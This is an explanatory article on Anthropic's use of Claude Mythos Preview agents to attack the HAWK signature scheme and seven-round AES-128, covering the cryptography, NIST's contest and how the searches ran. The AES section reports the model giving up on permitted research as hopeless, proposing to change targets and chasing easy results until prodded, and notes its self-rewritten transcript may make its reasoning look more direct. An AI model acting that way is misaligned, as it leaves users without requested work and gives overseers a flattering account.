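# Claude Mythos Preview's attacks on the HAWK signature scheme and on reduced-round AES-128

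## What signature schemes and ciphers do, and what it means to break one

On July 28, 2026, the AI company Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic algorithms that it had found with its language model Claude Mythos Preview. One recovers secret keys of HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was then a candidate for a US government standard. The other is a faster attack on a version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher, shortened from ten rounds to seven. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) states that neither attack affects a system in use, because nobody had deployed HAWK and the full AES is as secure as before.

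### Signatures and block ciphers

A digital signature scheme gives its user a secret key and a matching public key. The user combines the secret key with a message to compute a short piece of data called a signature. Anyone who has the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and the check fails if even one letter of the message has changed. A web browser runs this kind of check when it opens a secure page, to make sure it has reached the real site. Software and firmware updates also carry signatures, so that a device can check where they came from.

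A signature scheme must make forgery hard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the standards for much of the world's cryptography, assumes that an attacker can collect genuine signatures on up to 2^64 messages of their choice. The attacker must still be unable to produce a valid signature on any new message. Key recovery is more serious than a single forgery, because anyone who computes the secret key can sign any message. In HAWK, several secret keys fit the same public key, and an attacker can sign with any of them, not just the owner's.

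A block cipher uses a single key, shared by both parties, to turn a fixed-size block of data (16 bytes in AES) into an unreadable block and back. It scrambles the block by repeating a round of fairly simple operations that mix the data and add key material. AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, has ten rounds.

Full AES-128 has resisted attack since NIST adopted it in 2001, so cryptanalysts attack versions with fewer rounds. The safety margin is the number of rounds between the longest version they can attack and the full cipher. They usually assume chosen plaintexts, meaning that the attacker can pick inputs, have them encrypted under the unknown key and see the results. The seven-round attack needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts, more than anyone will ever encrypt under a single key. It still counts as an attack because it takes less work than trying every key.

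### Security as a power of two

Trying every possible key always works. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, and cryptographers therefore write the work any attack requires as a power of two and call the exponent "bits" of security. Each extra bit doubles the work and ten extra bits multiply it by about a thousand, so two attacks with similar exponents can require very different amounts of work.

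By one estimate, the main step of the attack on HAWK-256, a weakened version of the scheme that its designers offered to cryptanalysts as a challenge, takes 2^38 operations, or about 275 billion. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026), the paper behind Anthropic's HAWK announcement, reports recovering a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on a single server. The new attack on seven-round AES takes roughly 2^89 operations, about two quadrillion times as many. If the server performed the 2^38 operations in three hours, and each operation took equally long in both attacks, the AES attack would take about 770 billion years, more than fifty times the age of the universe. A million such servers would still need 770,000 years.

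The steps differ in size, which matters when comparing two exponents. In the AES attack, a step is roughly one run of the cipher. The 2^38 figure comes from a rule of thumb for lattice problems that leaves out many of the smaller parts of the work. Straznickas and Weis also estimate the gate count, or number of elementary logic operations, for the same computation, which finished in an afternoon, and get 2^52.

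### Exponential time, and the lattice problem behind HAWK

An attack's work in bits is a figure for one key size, and designers care at least as much about how that work grows when they enlarge the key. If an attack takes n^3 steps on a problem of size n, the work grows polynomially, and doubling n multiplies it by eight. If it takes 2^n steps, the work grows exponentially, and doubling n squares it, from about 10^30 steps at n = 100 to about 10^60 at n = 200. Public-key cryptography relies on the gap between the two, since the honest user's work should grow polynomially and the attacker's exponentially.

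A polynomial-time attack usually makes a scheme unusable, because larger keys then slow the attacker hardly more than they slow the user. A faster attack that still takes exponential time does less damage. If it takes 2^(n/2) steps where the old one took 2^n, the designers can restore the original security level by doubling n, though this makes keys larger and operations slower.

For HAWK, the quantity that grows is the dimension of a lattice, which is a regular grid of points. In the plane, a lattice looks like the crossings on a sheet of graph paper, possibly stretched or slanted. Two arrows from the origin are enough to describe it, because every point is a whole-number combination of the two. Such a set of arrows is called a basis, and a lattice has many. Some bases consist of short arrows at nearly right angles, which make the grid easy to work with, while others consist of long arrows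 that point in almost the same direction and make the grid's shape hard to see.

The shortest vector problem (SVP) is to find the lattice point nearest to the origin, other than the origin itself, given only a basis, possibly a bad one. In a two-dimensional drawing, anyone can do this by eye. In several hundred dimensions, no efficient method is known. By the rule of thumb that Straznickas and Weis use, the work required in dimension β is about 2^(0.292β), so it doubles with every three or four extra dimensions.

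Lattice-reduction algorithms turn a bad basis into a better one by going through the lattice in blocks and solving SVP inside each block, so an attacker does not have to solve it in the whole lattice at once. The amount of computation depends mostly on the block size. For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions meant for use, the lattice has 1,024 dimensions, and the designers had calculated that an attacker would need a block size of 452. The new attack needs 257. The formula gives 2^132 for a block size of 452 and 2^75 for 257.

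So the attack is a large improvement, but it still takes exponential time. The paper's abstract mentions a "polynomial-time reduction" because the number of SVP problems to solve grows polynomially, but each one still takes exponential time. Straznickas and Weis did not try HAWK-512. Going by their gate counts, the step that took hours for HAWK-256 would take the same server roughly six million years, leaving aside the memory it would need.

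### Why NIST is looking for new signatures, and how

The signature schemes in common use today, RSA and ECDSA, rest on number theory problems that a large quantum computer could solve quickly. Nobody has built such a machine, but replacing the world's cryptography takes many years, and NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2022) says the agency opened a public process to choose successors in December 2016. "Post-quantum" algorithms run on ordinary computers. *PQC for Engineers* (2024), a draft guide from the IETF, which writes the internet's technical standards, describes them as built on problems that are hard for both quantum and conventional computers. The attack on HAWK uses no quantum computer, so the scheme fell short against conventional ones.

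The first contest produced three signature schemes: ML-DSA (originally Dilithium), FN-DSA (Falcon) and SLH-DSA (SPHINCS+). ML-DSA and FN-DSA both depend on structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity that keeps keys small. A new attack on that structure might weaken both schemes. In 2022 NIST therefore asked for more signature schemes, preferably ones not based on structured lattices, and also for ones with short signatures and fast verification.

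*Status Report on the First Round of the Additional Digital Signature Schemes* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2024) describes how NIST's contest runs. Teams sent in 50 proposals by June 2023. NIST first checked only whether each package was complete, with a specification, working code, test values and statements about intellectual property, and accepted 40. It then posted them for anyone to examine and attack. NIST judges the schemes first on security, then on cost and performance, and then on features such as simplicity and flexibility. It encourages submitters to prove their schemes secure but does not require it. In October 2024, NIST narrowed the field to 14.

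On May 14, 2026, nine candidates advanced to a third round that should last about two years, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). HAWK was the only lattice scheme among them.

A contest like this depends on people trying to break the entries. NIST's *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, a mailing-list message from December 2025, again asked cryptographers to attack the candidates and look for errors in their security proofs. Finding a serious problem in a candidate is normal, and it does much less harm before banks and phone makers have adopted the scheme than after.

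Under these rules, an attack that no one can carry out may still defeat a proposal. NIST sorts schemes into five security categories. For the lowest, an attack must take at least as much computation as a search through all the keys of a 128-bit cipher such as AES-128; Ounsworth (2024), in *security category reference*, quotes the definition on the pqc-forum, the public mailing list for NIST's post-quantum candidates. Another message there, *Update on category 1 security*, uses 2^143 gates as the threshold, but allows that an attack below it might be excusable if it needs enormous amounts of memory or very long chains of computation. HAWK's designers had estimated that attacking HAWK-512 would take 2^150 gates. The new attack needs at most 2^108, which is below the threshold by a factor of about 34 billion, and any allowance for memory would have to be very generous to make up the difference.

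Larger keys could restore the security, but they would make it harder for HAWK to meet a second NIST rule. NIST already had two lattice signatures, Dilithium and Falcon, so it required any further one to have at least one large performance advantage over both. The argument for HAWK was its compact keys and fast signing. Anthropic estimates that the keys would have to double in size to make up the lost security, which would remove much of the reason for choosing HAWK.

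### A bug, a weak design, a practical break

People use the word "broken" for failures with very different consequences. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), an analysis written for security managers, distinguishes between coding bugs, designs that are weaker than claimed, and practical breaks of a scheme at full strength. These categories are useful, though not all the cases fit them neatly.

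A coding bug is a programmer's mistake in implementing sound mathematics. The program may skip a check, or leak keys by taking slightly longer with some than with others. The maintainers fix the code and users install the update. Other programs that implement the same algorithm correctly are unaffected.

When a design is weaker than claimed, every program that implements it correctly has the weakness, and patching the program can't remove it. The designers have to change a parameter, such as the key size, or users have to move to another algorithm. HAWK has this kind of weakness, because its lattice has a symmetry that its designers had not known an attacker could find and use.

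The same analysis also puts the AES result in this category, which seems to overstate the damage to AES a little. Nobody offers seven-round AES for use, and the new attack doesn't refute any claim about the ten-round cipher. It reduces the measured security margin only slightly, because cryptanalysts could already attack seven rounds in theory.

A practical break defeats a scheme in the form its designers meant people to use, with resources an attacker could realistically have. The standard recent example is SIKE, a method for agreeing on encryption keys that had reached the fourth round of NIST's first contest. In 2022 Castryck and Decru found an attack that broke it completely, in about an hour on a laptop. HAWK-256 was a practice target, small enough to give cryptanalysts a chance, so recovering real HAWK-256 keys in a few hours on a single server is not a practical break of HAWK. The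 versions proposed for use are still too hard to break in practice.

### Claude Mythos Preview and its earlier findings

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on April 7, 2026, is a general-purpose language model that can write text and computer code and work through long tasks with software tools. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, write that Anthropic did not train it specifically to find security holes; the skill came with general gains in coding, reasoning and working unaided. The model was good enough at finding them that Anthropic held back a general release. The company instead gave it to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers, through a program called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before similar models became widely available.

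Those early tests covered cryptography only as code. Most programs rely on shared libraries for encryption, so one mistake in a popular library can affect many products. Mythos Preview found weaknesses in several of the most popular ones, in their code for TLS (the protocol behind secure web pages), SSH (used for remote login) and AES-GCM (a way of encrypting whole messages with AES). Some would have let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt traffic. Carlini and colleagues attribute all of them to oversights in the implementation. One was in wolfSSL, a library that runs on billions of devices. According to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*, it could have allowed forged certificates until the maintainers patched it.

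AES appears in both sets of findings. The April findings were mistakes in the code around the cipher, which itself worked correctly. The July attack exploits the structure of AES, which is the same in every correct implementation. Those implementations are protected by having three more rounds than the version attacked.

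## HAWK and its analysis from 2022 to May 2026

HAWK grew out of an attempt to simplify Falcon, the lattice signature scheme NIST chose in 2022. *Hawk* (2022), by Ducas, Postlethwaite and two other cryptographers in the Netherlands, proposed signing with the simplest lattice, the grid of all points with whole-number coordinates. The grid itself is public knowledge, so the scheme hides only its rotation.

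### A grid with hidden axes

In a small example, the secret key B consists of the arrows (2, 1) and (1, 1), which form a basis of the ordinary grid. To make the public key, the owner computes inner products, multiplying the matching coordinates of two arrows and adding the results. The inner product of the first arrow with itself is 4 + 1 = 5, the second with itself gives 2, and the two together give 3. The public key Q is the table with rows (5, 3) and (3, 2). In symbols, Q = B\*B, where B\* is B with rows and columns exchanged.

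An arrow's inner product with itself is its squared length, and the inner product of two arrows, together with their lengths, determines the angle between them. Anyone who has Q therefore knows that the arrows have lengths √5 and √2 and lie about 18 degrees apart, but not where they point. A quarter turn takes them to (−1, 2) and (−1, 1), which give the same table. Eight whole-number bases, including mirror images, give this Q.

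An attacker can find one by hand in a minute. Q describes the ordinary grid, so some combinations of the unknown arrows must have length one. The first arrow minus the second has squared length 5 − 6 + 2 = 1. The first minus twice the second has squared length 5 − 12 + 8 = 1, and the inner product of these two combinations is zero. The attacker takes them as the axes, works backwards and gets (2, −1) and (1, −1), a mirror image of the secret key that is just as good for signing. Recovering the hidden orientation of a known lattice is called the lattice isomorphism problem (LIP). In many dimensions, the hard part is finding the arrows of length one, which is a shortest vector problem.

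HAWK-512 uses 1,024 dimensions, so a full table of inner products would have over a million entries. To keep the keys small, the designers gave the lattice extra structure. B is a two-by-two table of polynomials f, g, F and G, each with 512 coefficients, chosen so that fG − gF = 1. The coefficients of f and g are random whole numbers between −4 and 4, which keeps the basis short. Multiplying a polynomial by X shifts every coefficient one place and moves the last one to the front with its sign changed. One arrow therefore determines 511 others, which reduces the public key to two polynomials. B\* also involves complex conjugation, because X behaves like a complex number here.

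LIP for lattices of this kind is called the module lattice isomorphism problem, or module-LIP. According to the scheme's specification, *HAWK* (Bos, Bronchain and colleagues, 2025), computing a HAWK secret key from the public key is an instance of module-LIP. About two million tables of polynomials fit each HAWK-512 public key. An attacker can sign with any whole-number matrix B' for which B'\*B' = Q, even if it isn't one of those tables.

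### Signing without floating-point arithmetic

The signer hashes the message together with a random value to get a string of bits (1,024 in HAWK-512). Halving each bit gives a point whose coordinates are all 0 or ½. The signature is a lattice point close to this point, with distance measured by Q.

Suppose the message in the small example gives the point halfway along the first arrow. The owner, who knows B, can compute that this is (1, ½) on the ordinary grid. The nearest grid points are (1, 0) and (1, 1), both at distance ½. The first secret arrow minus the second gives (1, 0), and the second alone gives (1, 1), so either combination is a good signature. A verifier can use Q to compute the distance without knowing B. Someone who has only Q and rounds half of the first arrow to either zero or one whole arrow gets a point about 1.1 away. In two dimensions, they can find a closer point with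 a little trial and error, but in 1,024 dimensions an attacker needs lattice reduction to find one close enough.

A signer who always took the nearest point would gradually reveal the secret basis. An attack broke NTRUSign, an ancestor of both Falcon and HAWK, by exploiting such leaks in its signatures. Modern schemes therefore choose randomly among nearby points, with closer ones more likely. In Falcon's lattice, this choice takes high-precision floating-point arithmetic, which handles numbers with a fractional part. Many small chips have no hardware for it, and programmers find it hard to write such code without leaking secrets through its timing. On the ordinary grid, the signer can choose each coordinate separately, using only whole numbers and two short precomputed tables.

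Ducas and colleagues found that HAWK signs faster than Falcon. On a desktop processor, a HAWK-512 signature took 50 microseconds and a Falcon-512 signature took 193. Without using floating-point hardware, they took 168 and 2,449 microseconds. HAWK was slower at verification under the same restriction, taking 178 microseconds to Falcon's 53. HAWK-512 also runs in 14 kilobytes of memory, including key generation.

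The savings in size were smaller. The table gives sizes in bytes. The HAWK figures come from the specification, Falcon's key size from Ducas and colleagues, and ML-DSA's key size from NIST's standard. The signature sizes for Falcon and ML-DSA come from *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026), an article on the contest.

| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-512 | 1,024 | 555 | 1,579 |
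| Falcon-512 | 897 | 666 | 1,563 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | 3,732 |

HAWK's signatures are 111 bytes shorter than Falcon's and its public keys are 127 bytes longer, so a certificate, which contains one of each, is about the same size with either scheme. HAWK's main attraction over Falcon was therefore its signing procedure. Both schemes are much more compact than ML-DSA-44, though ML-DSA-44 targets a slightly higher security category.

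### HAWK in NIST's contest

A team of ten, from research institutes and from companies such as NXP and PQShield, submitted HAWK to NIST on June 1, 2023. It was one of seven lattice schemes among the 40 first-round candidates, and the only one of the seven among the 14 candidates that NIST advanced to the second round in October 2024.

NIST kept HAWK for its performance, and Alagic and colleagues mentioned in particular that it uses no floating-point arithmetic. They also warned that HAWK's security arguments relied on problems less well studied than Falcon's, and asked cryptographers to examine them more closely. Mattsson (2026) raised similar doubts in a February pqc-forum discussion, *High‑level comments on additional signature schemes*, listing HAWK's lower maturity and its reliance on LIP as disadvantages. In May, HAWK advanced again as one of the last nine candidates.

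### The designers' own estimate

Throughout this period, the best known way to recover a key was to run lattice reduction on the public key until it produced a vector of length one. Bos and colleagues estimated that this would take a block size of 211 for HAWK-256, 452 for HAWK-512 and 940 for HAWK-1024. Forging a signature without the key would take block sizes of 211, 452 and 1,009, respectively.

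They based these figures on experiments in lattices of at most 260 dimensions. As the block size increased, the shortest vector found shrank slowly, then its length dropped suddenly to one. The block size at which this happened closely matched the prediction of an existing simulator, which the team then used for the full-size lattices. To turn block sizes into gate counts, they took the published gate count for one SVP computation, 2^141 for HAWK-512, and multiplied it by 512, a low estimate of how many such computations the attack needs. This gives 2^150 gates for HAWK-512, and the same method gives 2^288 for HAWK-1024.

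The estimate was cautious in some ways, because it left out several known overheads and did not count memory use, although the attack on HAWK-512 would need more than 2^100 bits of memory. The team also checked whether short secret keys made the attack easier. They found that keys below a certain length did, so the designers made the keys just long enough to avoid this.

None of this work tested for an attack that uses the polynomial structure. The experiments included lattices with that structure, which broke at the same block sizes as lattices without it, but the software treated every lattice as a plain table of whole numbers. Bos and colleagues write that they did not know how to exploit the structure. The results therefore showed that the structure did not help ordinary lattice reduction, but left open whether another method could use it.

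Ducas had found an algorithm that provably recovers the axes of a rotated grid by solving SVP in slightly more than half the grid's dimension. For HAWK-512 that means dimension 513, which is harder for an attacker than the 452 that the designers already assumed, so this theoretical result did not change the estimate.

### Attacks on module-LIP

Other researchers did attack the structure. They already knew that the most structured version of the problem, which has a single polynomial where HAWK has a pair, could be solved in polynomial time with a method that goes back to Gentry and Szydlo in 2002. Ducas and colleagues chose pairs for this reason.

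Mureau, Pellet-Mary, Pliatsok and Wallet published the first attack on pairs in 2024. It starts from an entry of the public key that equals f\*f + g\*g, where f\* is the complex conjugate of f. If the polynomials stand for real numbers only, conjugation changes nothing, and the attacker has to write a known value as a sum of two squares. The attacker can arrange the problem so that there are few ways to do this, then try them all. In HAWK the polynomials stand for complex numbers, which have two real components each, so the sum has four squares and far too many solutions to try. Similarly, the whole number 101 is a sum of two squares in 8 ways and a sum of four squares in 816, counting signs and order.

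Several groups then tried to close the gap. In 2025, Allombert, Pellet-Mary and van Woerden's *Cryptanalysis of rank-2 module-LIP* extended the attack to every number field (the number system used for the polynomial arithmetic) with at least one real embedding, a way to read all its numbers as real numbers, but HAWK's field has none. Two other teams showed that an attacker could recover HAWK keys by solving a certain problem in a quaternion algebra, where a times b need not equal b times a, but nobody knew an efficient way to solve that problem either.

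Straznickas and Weis pointed out in 2026 that these attacks all used only one symmetry of the number field, complex conjugation, which replaces X with 1/X. HAWK's field has two more symmetries that also undo themselves when applied twice. One replaces X with −X, which changes the sign of every second coefficient, and the July 2026 attack starts from it.

### What one more automorphism would do

Another line of work examined symmetries of the lattice itself. HAWK's proof of security against forgery relies on the hardness of the one-more shortest vector problem as well as module-LIP. In this problem, the attacker receives many short lattice vectors and has to produce a new one. The problem is hard only if its definition excludes vectors that anyone can make from the old ones, for example by changing the sign or multiplying by X.

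In 2024 Luo, Jiang, Pan and Wang found another transformation, the symplectic automorphism, that anyone can compute from the public key. In the two-dimensional example it is a quarter turn, so an attacker who has found one axis can turn it to get the other. Anyone could use the transformation to solve the problem as the designers had first defined it, so in February 2025 the HAWK team added it to the list of exclusions. HAWK's keys remained safe, because an attacker still has to find a first vector of length one.

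The designers acknowledged a larger limitation of the proof. The version of the problem it refers to is easy to solve at HAWK's actual key sizes, so the proof does not show how hard those keys are to attack. Larger keys would have fixed this, but the designers preferred small ones. They relied on the proof for the general design and on their lattice-reduction experiments for the parameters.

No one had yet checked whether the new list of automorphisms was complete. Daniël van Gent and HAWK designer Ludo Pulles proved in *HAWK: Having Automorphisms Weakens Key* (2025) that an attacker with a single automorphism not on the list could reduce key recovery to a problem in a lattice of at most half the dimension.

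The small example shows why. The grid in the plane has eight symmetries. Four are rotations by quarter turns, including the one that moves nothing, and anyone can compute them from Q. They help an attacker little, because a rotation that moves anything leaves only the origin in place. The other four are reflections. Each leaves every point on an axis or a diagonal in place, so an attacker who knew one could search only that line. The shortest arrow on the line has length 1 if it is an axis and √2 if it is a diagonal.

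In HAWK-512, the public key reveals 2,048 automorphisms, but the grid has vastly more. An attacker who has any other automorphism can combine it with known ones and apply the result repeatedly to get an automorphism that returns every point to its place after a prime number of steps. The points that this automorphism leaves in place form a smaller lattice, and the points perpendicular to them form another. The dimensions of the two lattices add up to 1,024, so at least one has dimension 512 or less. Van Gent and Pulles proved that that lattice contains a vector of length at most √2, and that any such vector can be used to recover the secret key quickly.

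Based on standard rules of thumb, the estimated block size needed to find that vector for HAWK-512 is 257, which would cut the number of security bits roughly in half. A random automorphism would weaken HAWK even more, typically leaving a lattice of fewer than ten dimensions, but van Gent and Pulles expected any automorphism an attacker could actually find to be highly structured.

They knew of no way to find a further automorphism, and wrote that their work did not affect HAWK's security. They took the theorem as a sign that such automorphisms are hard to compute, since otherwise module-LIP would be much easier than people believed. This argument depends on module-LIP being hard, and they conceded that the problem might be easier than assumed. Pulles (2025) presented the result at NIST's standardization conference on September 26, 2025, so NIST and the other teams heard about this possible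 route ten months before anyone announced an attack that used it.

NIST published its report on the second round (Alagic, Bros et al., 2026) in May 2026. In a passage that Straznickas and Weis quote, NIST wrote that the earlier module-LIP techniques "currently appear inapplicable" to HAWK's complex number fields. NIST encouraged further analysis of HAWK's assumptions, especially module-LIP in those fields.

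## How Anthropic ran the two searches

Two Anthropic researchers each ran one of the searches, and neither was an expert in the kind of cryptography involved. Each search took about a week and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage fees. *Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, assumes the company's real costs were much lower than this list price.

A language model on its own only produces text, so to do research it needs a harness, which is software that lets it run programs, keep notes, work with other copies of itself and keep working for days. The two searches used different harnesses, and the researchers had to intervene for different reasons.

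### The HAWK search

For HAWK, Anthropic used a harness similar to Claude Code, its coding tool. Several copies of Mythos Preview, called worker agents, ran in a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and could send each other messages. They could write programs in Python and Sage, a mathematics package, and consult the published cryptography literature.

The operator had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices. Anthropic says that the agents worked mostly independently and that the operator acted as a project manager, advising them, for example, on how to track their ideas and which software libraries to use for checking results.

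The agents started with a long literature review, which probably mattered a great deal because two of the attack's three steps adapt published work, namely Ducas's algorithm and van Gent and Pulles's theorem on extra automorphisms. The missing step was to compute such an automorphism from the public key, and the agents looked for a way to do this through mathematical reasoning and computer experiments.

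Two of the agents took up the idea that became the attack. One soon dropped it as infeasible, but the other kept working and found a way to make it succeed. They kept exchanging messages until both agreed that the attack worked. The search might well have missed the attack if only the first agent had looked at the idea.

The agents then wrote a program that carries out the whole attack, from public key to recovered secret key. Even someone who couldn't follow all the algebra could easily check the result by testing whether HAWK's own software accepts signatures made with the recovered key.

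Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours. Anthropic contrasts this with the two years of expert review that HAWK had already survived. The comparison is a little unfair to the human reviewers, because several agents worked at once and could start from van Gent and Pulles's theorem, which didn't exist for most of those two years.

Building on so much earlier work also made it harder to give credit correctly. Straznickas and Weis thank the HAWK team for helping them credit the right people for parts of the attack, and say that AI-assisted work makes attribution harder.

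### Getting the model to try AES

For AES, a researcher built a harness that let Mythos Preview propose hypotheses and test them by experiment, and asked it to improve on the best known attacks. At first the model wouldn't seriously try, because it considered the task hopeless, not because of safety rules. Its first runs ended with messages such as "this is the most-studied block cipher in existence". It wrote that the researcher would have to change the target to get a different outcome.

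The model's pessimistic assessment was understandable, since many good cryptographers had spent years on the same problem. The researcher replied that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve", so they don't try, and that they need a good amount of prompting. The wording suggests that the researcher was writing to one copy of Claude that managed the others. In response, Claude rewrote the harness with new instructions to search for novel ideas. This led to some ideas for better attacks on six rounds.

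The researcher then asked "why not do aes-128 r7?", meaning seven rounds. Over the next three days, the researcher sent the model only three more substantive messages. A few hours in, the model was still looking for simple attacks, and the researcher wrote "we want to find new attacks". By the next morning, the model had proposed switching to another cipher, and the researcher replied "no we don't want to change the targets". That night the researcher repeated that "we are not looking for low hanging fruit" and asked for proper research.

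Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, called these prompts, spelling mistakes included, the best part of Anthropic's announcement. The prompts contain no cryptography. *Notes on the Anthropic cryptographic blogpost* sums them up as "keep trying", and its author is unsure what to make of a model that gives up on something it can do. Anthropic reports that a similar prompt also helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra.

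Because of the early refusals, a tester who gave Mythos Preview this task for an afternoon and accepted its first answer would have concluded that the model couldn't do it. The same LessWrong post raises this concern about outside evaluators, who often get only a short time with a new model before they have to report on it.

Mythos Preview had produced several hundred million tokens by the time it found the Möbius Bridge, the fingerprint at the centre of the new attack. A token is a short piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. The attack reached the form that Anthropic published a few days later, after about a billion tokens in total, which is enough text for several thousand novels.

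### The session that produced the Möbius Bridge

Anthropic also released *Mythos Preview’s Chain of Thought in Discovering the AES Möbius Bridge* (2026), a record of the session in which the idea first appeared. Mythos Preview rewrote the raw transcript for clarity, keeping every action in order but summarizing the programs it ran and their output. Apart from the abstract, no human edited the text. The record is better evidence of what the model did than of what it was thinking at the time, because the model already knew the outcome when it rewrote the transcript and may have made its reasoning look more direct than it was.

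The agent in this session had the role of "inventor" and was told to find a new family of attacks on six-round AES-128. The family had to be as new as differential cryptanalysis, which follows the difference between two inputs through a cipher, was in 1990. The instructions ruled out five known families as the main approach, including meet-in-the-middle attacks. The harness had already tried about 200 variants of these at six rounds, and none had improved on the best published attack.

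The agent had 30 processor cores, 24 hours, and a program that would encrypt or decrypt any block under a secret key. To prevent cheating, the program stopped if the agent asked it to check more than 16 guesses at the key. The agent didn't have to beat any record. A new kind of pattern that persisted through at least four rounds would count as a success, even if it led to no attack. The agent's brief included the line "The first differential attack didn't beat anything — it invented the game." The model probably wrote much of the brief itself, since it had rewritten the harness to demand novel ideas.

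The agent first read what earlier agents had left in a shared folder. The folder held a table of the best published attacks, a list of seven proven facts about reduced-round AES, and a board of twelve results from the previous batch of agents. A result counted as validated only if it held for all three random keys tested. Agents also had to name any published attack that was better than their own. None of the twelve results improved on the published records.

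One of those agents had examined all 16 ways of placing a certain meet-in-the-middle attack on seven rounds and found that they all required guessing the same number of key bytes. Six others had each proved, in a different way, that another family of attacks could not beat trying every key at seven rounds. In a review, a critic, apparently another agent, told later agents to stop repeating this proof. The review is dated April 9, 2026, two days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so the AES search was well under way by then.

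Four earlier inventors had also left notes. One had found an irregularity in three-round AES that shows up for about 9% of keys. Another had proved that certain parts of the cipher's state take every possible value equally often after three rounds. None of the four had turned a discovery into a better attack.

AES treats each byte as a number in a system of 256 elements, with its own addition, multiplication and division. Adding two bytes means comparing them bit by bit and writing a 1 wherever they differ, so addition and subtraction are the same operation. In each round, a table called the S-box replaces every byte with another. It first takes the byte's reciprocal (1/x, with zero left as zero), then scrambles the bits with a linear map and adds a constant.

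The agent noticed that all four inventors had looked for patterns in sums and counts. None had looked for patterns based on multiplication, or on Möbius transformations, which are functions of the form (ax + b)/(cx + d). The reciprocal is a simple example, with a = d = 0 and b = c = 1. The agent decided to explore this gap, and began by rejecting a series of ideas:

- **Squaring every byte.** Squaring fits well with addition, multiplication and reciprocals, so most of AES would carry the pattern along. The linear map inside the S-box destroys it.
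- **Following the ratio of two bytes instead of their difference.** Taking reciprocals turns a ratio into its own reciprocal, which is easy to track. But researchers had published this idea in 2002, and it belonged to a family that the brief ruled out.
- **Following the difference and the product of two bytes together.** Both pass through the reciprocal in a predictable way. But together they determine the two bytes, so there is no simplification. In the same way, anyone who knows that two ordinary numbers add up to 5 and multiply to 6 can work out that they are 2 and 3.
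- **Treating the state as a four-by-four matrix and following its rank.** The step that shifts each row by a different amount changes the rank.

The agent concluded from the third failure that a useful quantity has to leave out some information about the data, and that the cipher's operations must not bring that information back. The fingerprint in the published attack meets both conditions. It stays the same whatever the value of one unknown key byte, so the attacker no longer has to guess that byte. The attacker can also undo the linear map that had made the squaring idea fail, because the map is public and reversible.

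According to Anthropic, the agent proposed and rejected several more ideas before it arrived at the Möbius transform. It then checked the idea with algebra and computation and wrote a report, which later agents used to develop the rest of the attack.

The session's assignment complicates the account in Anthropic's announcement. The researcher had already asked for seven rounds, but this agent was still working on six. Its brief also ruled out meet-in-the-middle attacks, yet the idea became useful only when later agents applied it to one. The restriction may have helped by keeping the agent away from methods that others had already studied thoroughly.

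The HAWK agents discussed the key idea with each other as they worked. In the released AES session, a single agent learned from other agents only through the files they had left.

Some of the agents' work in both searches produced nothing useful, which seems normal for this way of doing research. In a separate project on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, Anthropic used 60 agents. Two developed the key ideas, 13 contributed ideas to them, 30 tried and failed to find new ideas, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped write the first version of the paper.

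### The time people spent checking

People could check the HAWK attack by running it, but nobody can run the AES attack, so they had to convince themselves in other ways that it would work.

Checking the attack took much longer than finding it. Anthropic's researchers spent several hundred hours writing the paper and learning enough cryptography to validate the attack. Two of them needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. The $100,000 covers only the model's work, not the researchers' time.

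Nasr and Carlini likewise report in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box* that the model needed tens of hours to produce the core idea, while they needed hundreds to check it. They estimate that they could have finished the paper about ten times faster if software could verify such an attack without running it.

Nasr and Carlini had a language model do part of the checking by running tests they had designed. For example, it tried the complete attack on a miniature cipher built like AES and tested the attack's individual parts on AES itself. Six outside cryptographers, including several who had developed the earlier attacks that this one improves, commented on an early draft.

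### How autonomous the work was

Anthropic's descriptions of Claude's autonomy in the AES work are slightly inconsistent. The announcement says in one place that Claude discovered the attack "fully autonomously" and in another "almost entirely autonomously". Nasr and Carlini make the strongest claim, that a language model made the improvements autonomously, "fully end to end". For HAWK, the announcement says "semi-autonomously". Straznickas and Weis call most of the mathematical discoveries "AI-assisted" and say they mainly directed, organized and verified the work.

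The strong wording seems fair as a description of the mathematics in the AES attack. The published prompts contain no technical hints, and the researchers had to study the subject for weeks before they could judge the result, so it seems unlikely that they supplied the idea.

The researcher steered the model, though, by choosing AES, moving the target from six rounds to seven and refusing to let it switch to another cipher. When the model looked for easy results, the researcher told it that they weren't good enough. Without those few messages, the search would probably have ended with no result or with an attack on a different cipher. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* describes the role of human prompting as small, which is true only of the number of words.

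During the search, agents tested their own results and the critic decided which lines of work to abandon. The researcher set the overall standard, which was a result worth publishing. After the search, people judged whether the attack was correct and decided whether to release it.

The HAWK search is harder to assess because Anthropic released the researcher's prompts and a session record only for AES. The HAWK operator was trained in a neighbouring field and could have given more technical help than the AES researcher. Anthropic says the operator's advice was nontechnical, but outsiders can't check this against the messages. Anthropic and the paper use weaker terms for HAWK, which may reflect a larger human role or just more cautious authors.

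## The key-recovery attack on HAWK

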